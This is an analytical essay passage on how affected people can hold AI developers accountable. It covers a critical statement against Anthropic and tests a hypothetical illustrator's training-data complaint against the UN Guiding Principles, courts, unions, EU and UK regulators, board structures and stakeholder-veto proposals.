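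On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the non-profit Center for AI Safety released *The MisAnthropic Statement*. Its signers accused Anthropic of using "safety branding" to court investors, employees and the public while it "quietly weakened its safety pledges", and called it "not a safe AI company". *'Not a safe AI company'* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the Center, in a separate announcement, cited Anthropic's dropped pause commitments. More than 1,000 people had signed by 24 November, according to the Center's newsletter, *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026).

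The word "quietly" is unfair, because Anthropic announced and explained the February change in a public post. The complaint about branding is harder to dismiss, because a reputation for caution helps a company sell shares even after it has dropped the promise behind it. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) quotes a spokesperson's general reply to critics, which was that the company had sought to make safety "something on which AI companies compete" and remained true to its vision. This reply describes Anthropic's intentions, but the critics object to having to rely on those intentions.

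Some of the signers had been involved in other disputes with AI companies. They include Ed Newton-Rex, the campaigner for training with consent, and Mary Rasenberger, who heads the Authors Guild. The Guild had praised Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement only four months earlier, so the payment evidently didn't win her general trust in the company. (The statement concerns safety and power, and she may still think the settlement was a good one.)

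The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta gradually abandoned their bans on military uses of their AI.

### One illustrator's complaint under the UN criteria

Principle 31 of the United Nations' *Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights* (Ruggie, 2011) sets out eight criteria for judging how companies handle complaints outside the courts. The principles are not a treaty and create no new legal duties. According to *UNGPs Grievance mechanisms and remediation*, a grievance can rest on a law, a promise or general notions of fairness. An artist could therefore complain about AI training that a court would consider lawful.

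Suppose an illustrator asks an image generator for a heron at dusk and gets a near copy of her own drawing. She wants to know whether the developer trained on it. She also wants payment and an end to the copies.

An illustrator whose drawing was used to train a model first has to find out where to complain. A complaints procedure is accessible if illustrators know about it and people who face obstacles, such as not reading English, get help using it. The company should also make the procedure predictable by telling her the steps, roughly how long each will take, and what she might get at the end. Outcomes could include a filter against near copies, a fee, or removal of her drawing from the next model's training data.

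The developer knows what it trained on and the complainant doesn't, so an equitable procedure has to give her reasonable access to the information and advice she needs. In practice, the developer would have to search its training data for the drawing, including copies others had posted, and tell her what it found. Under a transparent procedure, the developer would also keep her informed about her case and publish the results of complaints for everyone else. If those results showed that it had upheld two complaints out of 900, she might prefer to go straight to a lawyer.

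A complaints procedure is legitimate if the people it is meant for can trust it and someone is accountable for its fairness. An illustrator would have little reason to trust a decision by the manager who chose the training data. The criterion of engagement and dialogue requires a company to consult illustrators about the design of its procedure and to seek an agreed solution. If they can't agree, Ruggie wants an independent third party to decide, because a company can't legitimately be the sole judge of complaints against itself.

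The outcome must also be compatible with human rights, which include authors' moral and material interests in their work. A payment that barred an illustrator from speaking about her case might conflict with her freedom of expression. Finally, the company should learn from complaints. If 50 illustrators report near copies of their drawings, it should fix the filter for all artists instead of blocking only those 50 drawings.

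These criteria do more to improve the process than to determine the result. A later United Nations report noted that the principles do not explain what counts as an effective remedy. The developer could follow the procedure carefully and still persuade the third party that it owed her nothing, though she would at least know whether it had used her drawing.

### Courts and unions

Courts have the strongest powers over AI companies. They can make a developer hand over documents, pay damages and destroy files, and a class action got authors money from Anthropic. But a judge can act only on a breach of the law. If training on an artist's work was fair use, a court can't order the developer to ask her permission next time. Litigation is also slow, as the artists suing Stability AI have found.

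An organization can sometimes sue so that individuals don't have to. In November 2025 a Munich court ruled for GEMA, a German society that manages music rights, in a case against OpenAI over nine song lyrics. GEMA already had lawyers and records of who owned what. An illustrator would need a similar society that held rights in her drawings.

Collective bargaining can produce rules that no copyright court would order. After a strike in 2023, the Writers Guild of America won a contract that requires film and television studios to tell writers when material they receive came from AI, and that bars studios from requiring writers to use AI. The contract is binding, and the union can take breaches to arbitration, but it applies to the studios that signed it and not to the companies that build the models. OpenAI issued a joint statement with SAG-AFTRA about Sora, but this was not an employment contract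 like the writers' because the actors don't work for OpenAI.

Freelance illustrators have even less access to bargaining. American labour law protects collective bargaining by employees but not by independent contractors, who risk breaking competition law if they jointly set their prices. Illustrators can still campaign or sue together, but they would probably need a change in the law before they could safely refuse as a group to license their drawings below an agreed price.

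### Data protection regulators and the EU code

European data protection authorities can order a company to stop using personal data, delete it or pay a fine. They can intervene before anyone has proved a financial loss, unlike a court hearing a copyright claim. But their intervention can protect one affected group and hurt another. When Italy's authority used these powers against Replika, its order helped bring about the update that distressed so many users.

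Regulators often settle for less than critics want. In June 2024, at the request of Ireland's Data Protection Commission, Meta paused a plan to train AI on Europeans' public Facebook and Instagram posts. Meta resumed the plan in May 2025 with clearer notices and an easier objection form, but users still had to find the form themselves.

An illustrator would get only partial help from data protection authorities, because they protect personal data. Her name and photographs of her are personal data, but her drawing of a heron usually isn't. She might be able to stop a developer from using her name in captions, but the developer could still keep the drawing.

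The EU published a code of practice for general-purpose AI in July 2025. Developers who sign its copyright chapter agree to follow machine-readable opt-outs and take steps against infringing output. They also have to name a contact for copyright owners and accept electronic complaints that they have broken these commitments. OpenAI and Anthropic signed the code, while Meta refused.

To use the complaint procedure, the illustrator would identify her drawing, describe the evidence and say which commitment the developer had broken. A collecting society could do this for her. The developer must then act on the complaint diligently, without being arbitrary, and within a reasonable time, unless the complaint is plainly unfounded or repeats one the developer has already answered.

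The procedure is reasonably accessible but not very predictable by the standards of Principle 31. The code sets no fixed deadline and promises no payment. It also doesn't provide an independent decision-maker, so the developer judges the complaint against itself. The person complaining can still sue, which matters because a complaint can't compel the developer to compensate her.

The European Commission's AI Office enforces the EU's AI Act, the law behind the code. From August 2026, it can fine developers up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher. The Act expects the office to check whether developers have a copyright policy, but not to examine their training data work by work. A hundred similar complaints might persuade the office that a company wasn't following its policy, but one illustrator's complaint about a single picture probably wouldn't.

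Someone whose personal portfolio was scraped may not be able to find evidence for a complaint. Developers must publish a summary of their training data, but the European Commission's template asks large companies to list only the top 10% of the web domains they scraped, ranked by amount of content. A personal portfolio could easily fall outside that list.

### Pressure on the British government

In Britain, artists pressured lawmakers as well as companies. In December 2024, the government began consulting on what it called its preferred option, a copyright exception that would let AI developers train on protected works unless the owners opted out. Elton John, Dua Lipa and Paul McCartney were among those who objected.

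In March 2026 the government gave up that position, and it no longer has a preferred option. "We have listened," said the technology secretary, Liz Kendall, according to Engadget's *UK reverses course on AI copyright position after backlash*. The law firm Lewis Silkin reports that the government plans to gather more evidence and consider other approaches, while watching court cases and the market for licences.

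Unlike the companies' reversals, this one applied to every developer and protected artists who had never heard of the dispute, because it concerned the law. The illustrator didn't have to find a form or know a celebrity to benefit. But the campaigners only kept their existing rights and won no new ones. They got no payment for past training, developers still had no duty to disclose what they had used, and ministers could still return to an opt-out rule.

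British law also has limited reach over models built elsewhere. In 2025, the picture agency Getty Images dropped the training claim from its London lawsuit against Stability AI because it didn't have enough evidence that the training took place in Britain. An illustrator in Leeds may therefore have a strong right to refuse to let her work be used for training, but be unable to enforce it against a developer that trains its models in Oregon.

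People choose whether to respond to public consultations, which biases the results. In the government's December 2025 progress report, 88% of survey respondents wanted to require developers to get a licence in every case, and only 3% backed the opt-out. Creators had more reason to respond than, for example, people who use AI translation. The result shows that the objectors were numerous and organized, but it doesn't measure what the public wanted.

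### Who elects the boards

A seat on a company's board would give affected groups a say in decisions before the company makes them, when they are easiest to change. None of the groups in these disputes has a board seat at Anthropic or OpenAI.

Under Anthropic's October 2026 share filing, the Long-Term Benefit Trust can elect a majority of the board. Fortune's *Anthropic's dual-class share structure* (2026) reports that the trustees may not directly own the company's stock. On almost everything else, Anthropic's seven co-founders have 50.1% of the vote through a single share held by their company, so people who bought shares in November have almost no control.

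The trust can resist pressure for profit better than ordinary investors could, but it doesn't represent authors, subscribers or researchers. Anthropic said in 2023 that trustees would choose their own successors, so an author who thought they had neglected writers' interests couldn't vote them out. In *What could be more topical on the EAF*, an Effective Altruism Forum post that predates the filing, one critic called the trust and the board weak, opaque and influenced by investors. The rule against trustees owning stock answers part of that criticism.

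OpenAI has a different structure, but it doesn't let artists or users choose directors either. Under the restructuring it announced in *Built to benefit everyone* (2025), a non-profit foundation appoints the directors of the business and can remove them. The attorneys general of California and Delaware negotiated conditions before they let the restructuring go ahead, so public officials have some power to hold OpenAI to its mission. Artists and users can lobby those officials.

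Both companies are public benefit corporations under Delaware law. Their directors must balance shareholders' interests against a public purpose and the interests of people the company materially affects, who seem to include the illustrator. However, only shareholders can sue to enforce this duty, and they must together own 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, $2 million worth if that is less. A novelist's share of Anthropic's settlement would buy far too little stock to meet that threshold.

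### Proposals for binding participation

Wu and colleagues argue that companies should bind themselves to listen, as Odysseus had himself tied to the mast before he heard the Sirens. Semafor reports that an Anthropic board member used the same image in February to defend the opposite choice, writing that the company should avoid "tying" itself "to the mast". Odysseus knew which danger he would meet, whereas Anthropic says it couldn't predict the risks or its competitors' behaviour well enough to fix its response years ahead.

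That is a reasonable argument against committing to a decision in advance, but a weaker one against committing to who will take part in it. A company can agree to consult moderators on every new policy without knowing what the policies will be. Stack Exchange did this when it accepted a review period for moderators.

Wu and colleagues propose a review board of users, moderators and platform staff to examine the data a platform shares with AI companies and give permission where necessary, much as a university ethics board approves research on people. Before Stack Exchange's 2024 deal with OpenAI, such a board could have insisted that ChatGPT credit the person who wrote an answer as well as the site. The platform would have to give up its power to overrule or abolish the board, since otherwise the board could only advise.

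Wu and colleagues also recommend making it easier for members to leave a platform by letting them take their posts and contacts to a competitor. The platform then has a reason to listen to them even when no rule requires it. This would help a Stack Exchange contributor more than the illustrator, who can't remove her heron from a trained model. The recommendations come from one dispute on a site that depended on volunteers. No leading AI developer has yet tried a similar board with a veto.

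Williams and Freund make more modest suggestions for Anthropic. It could commit to minimum spending on its safety goals, or require the board to approve any release above a certain capability level. These rules would take little to adopt and would make neglect easier to spot, but they would not involve anyone outside the company.

### The case against stakeholder control

An organized group may not represent the people it speaks for. Wu and colleagues found that a small group of moderators and very active users did most of the planning at Stack Exchange. The rule on AI answers also affected newcomers asking their first question, but no one represented them in the negotiations. A seat for artists would have the same problem if the loudest opponents of AI chose who filled it. Holding elections with published turnout would help, as would picking some members at random from everyone affected.

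A veto can also block products that help other people. If illustrators could stop a developer from training on any published drawing, they might prevent imitations of their work but also block a tool that describes pictures to blind readers. A narrower veto, covering only models that generate images, would avoid this. Affected groups could instead have the power to delay a launch for a month while the company answers objections in public. Meta could have used such a month to ask Instagram users whether they wanted strangers to put them in pictures.

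Companies can object that a veto would bind them while their competitors carried on. Anthropic made this argument about pausing, and it also applies to consent, since a developer that asks every artist for consent may lose customers to one that doesn't. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #69* described the resulting cycle, in which looser commitments speed up development and give developers a reason to loosen them further. This competitive pressure is a good reason to put the most expensive obligations in law, where they apply to all developers, but it doesn't excuse a company from cheap ones, such as telling people it has used their names.

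The hardest objection is that affected groups want incompatible things. Many ChatGPT users campaigned to keep GPT-4o, while bereaved families sued over it. Hutiri and colleagues point out that even one song may have several singers, a writer and a producer, each with a claim to decide how AI uses it. They suggest checking permission whenever a user makes a request, with refusal as the default. A singer could then allow her voice in a school project and forbid it in an advertisement. This would let people who disagree set different terms for their own work, but the developer would still have to recognize the work and follow those terms.

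Asking each person for permission can't settle questions that need one answer for everyone, such as whether to release a model. The signers of *The MisAnthropic Statement* include Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute, and Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible. They agreed that Anthropic shouldn't be trusted with so much power. If Anthropic offered its critics one board seat, they would probably disagree about who should take it and how that person should vote on the next model.
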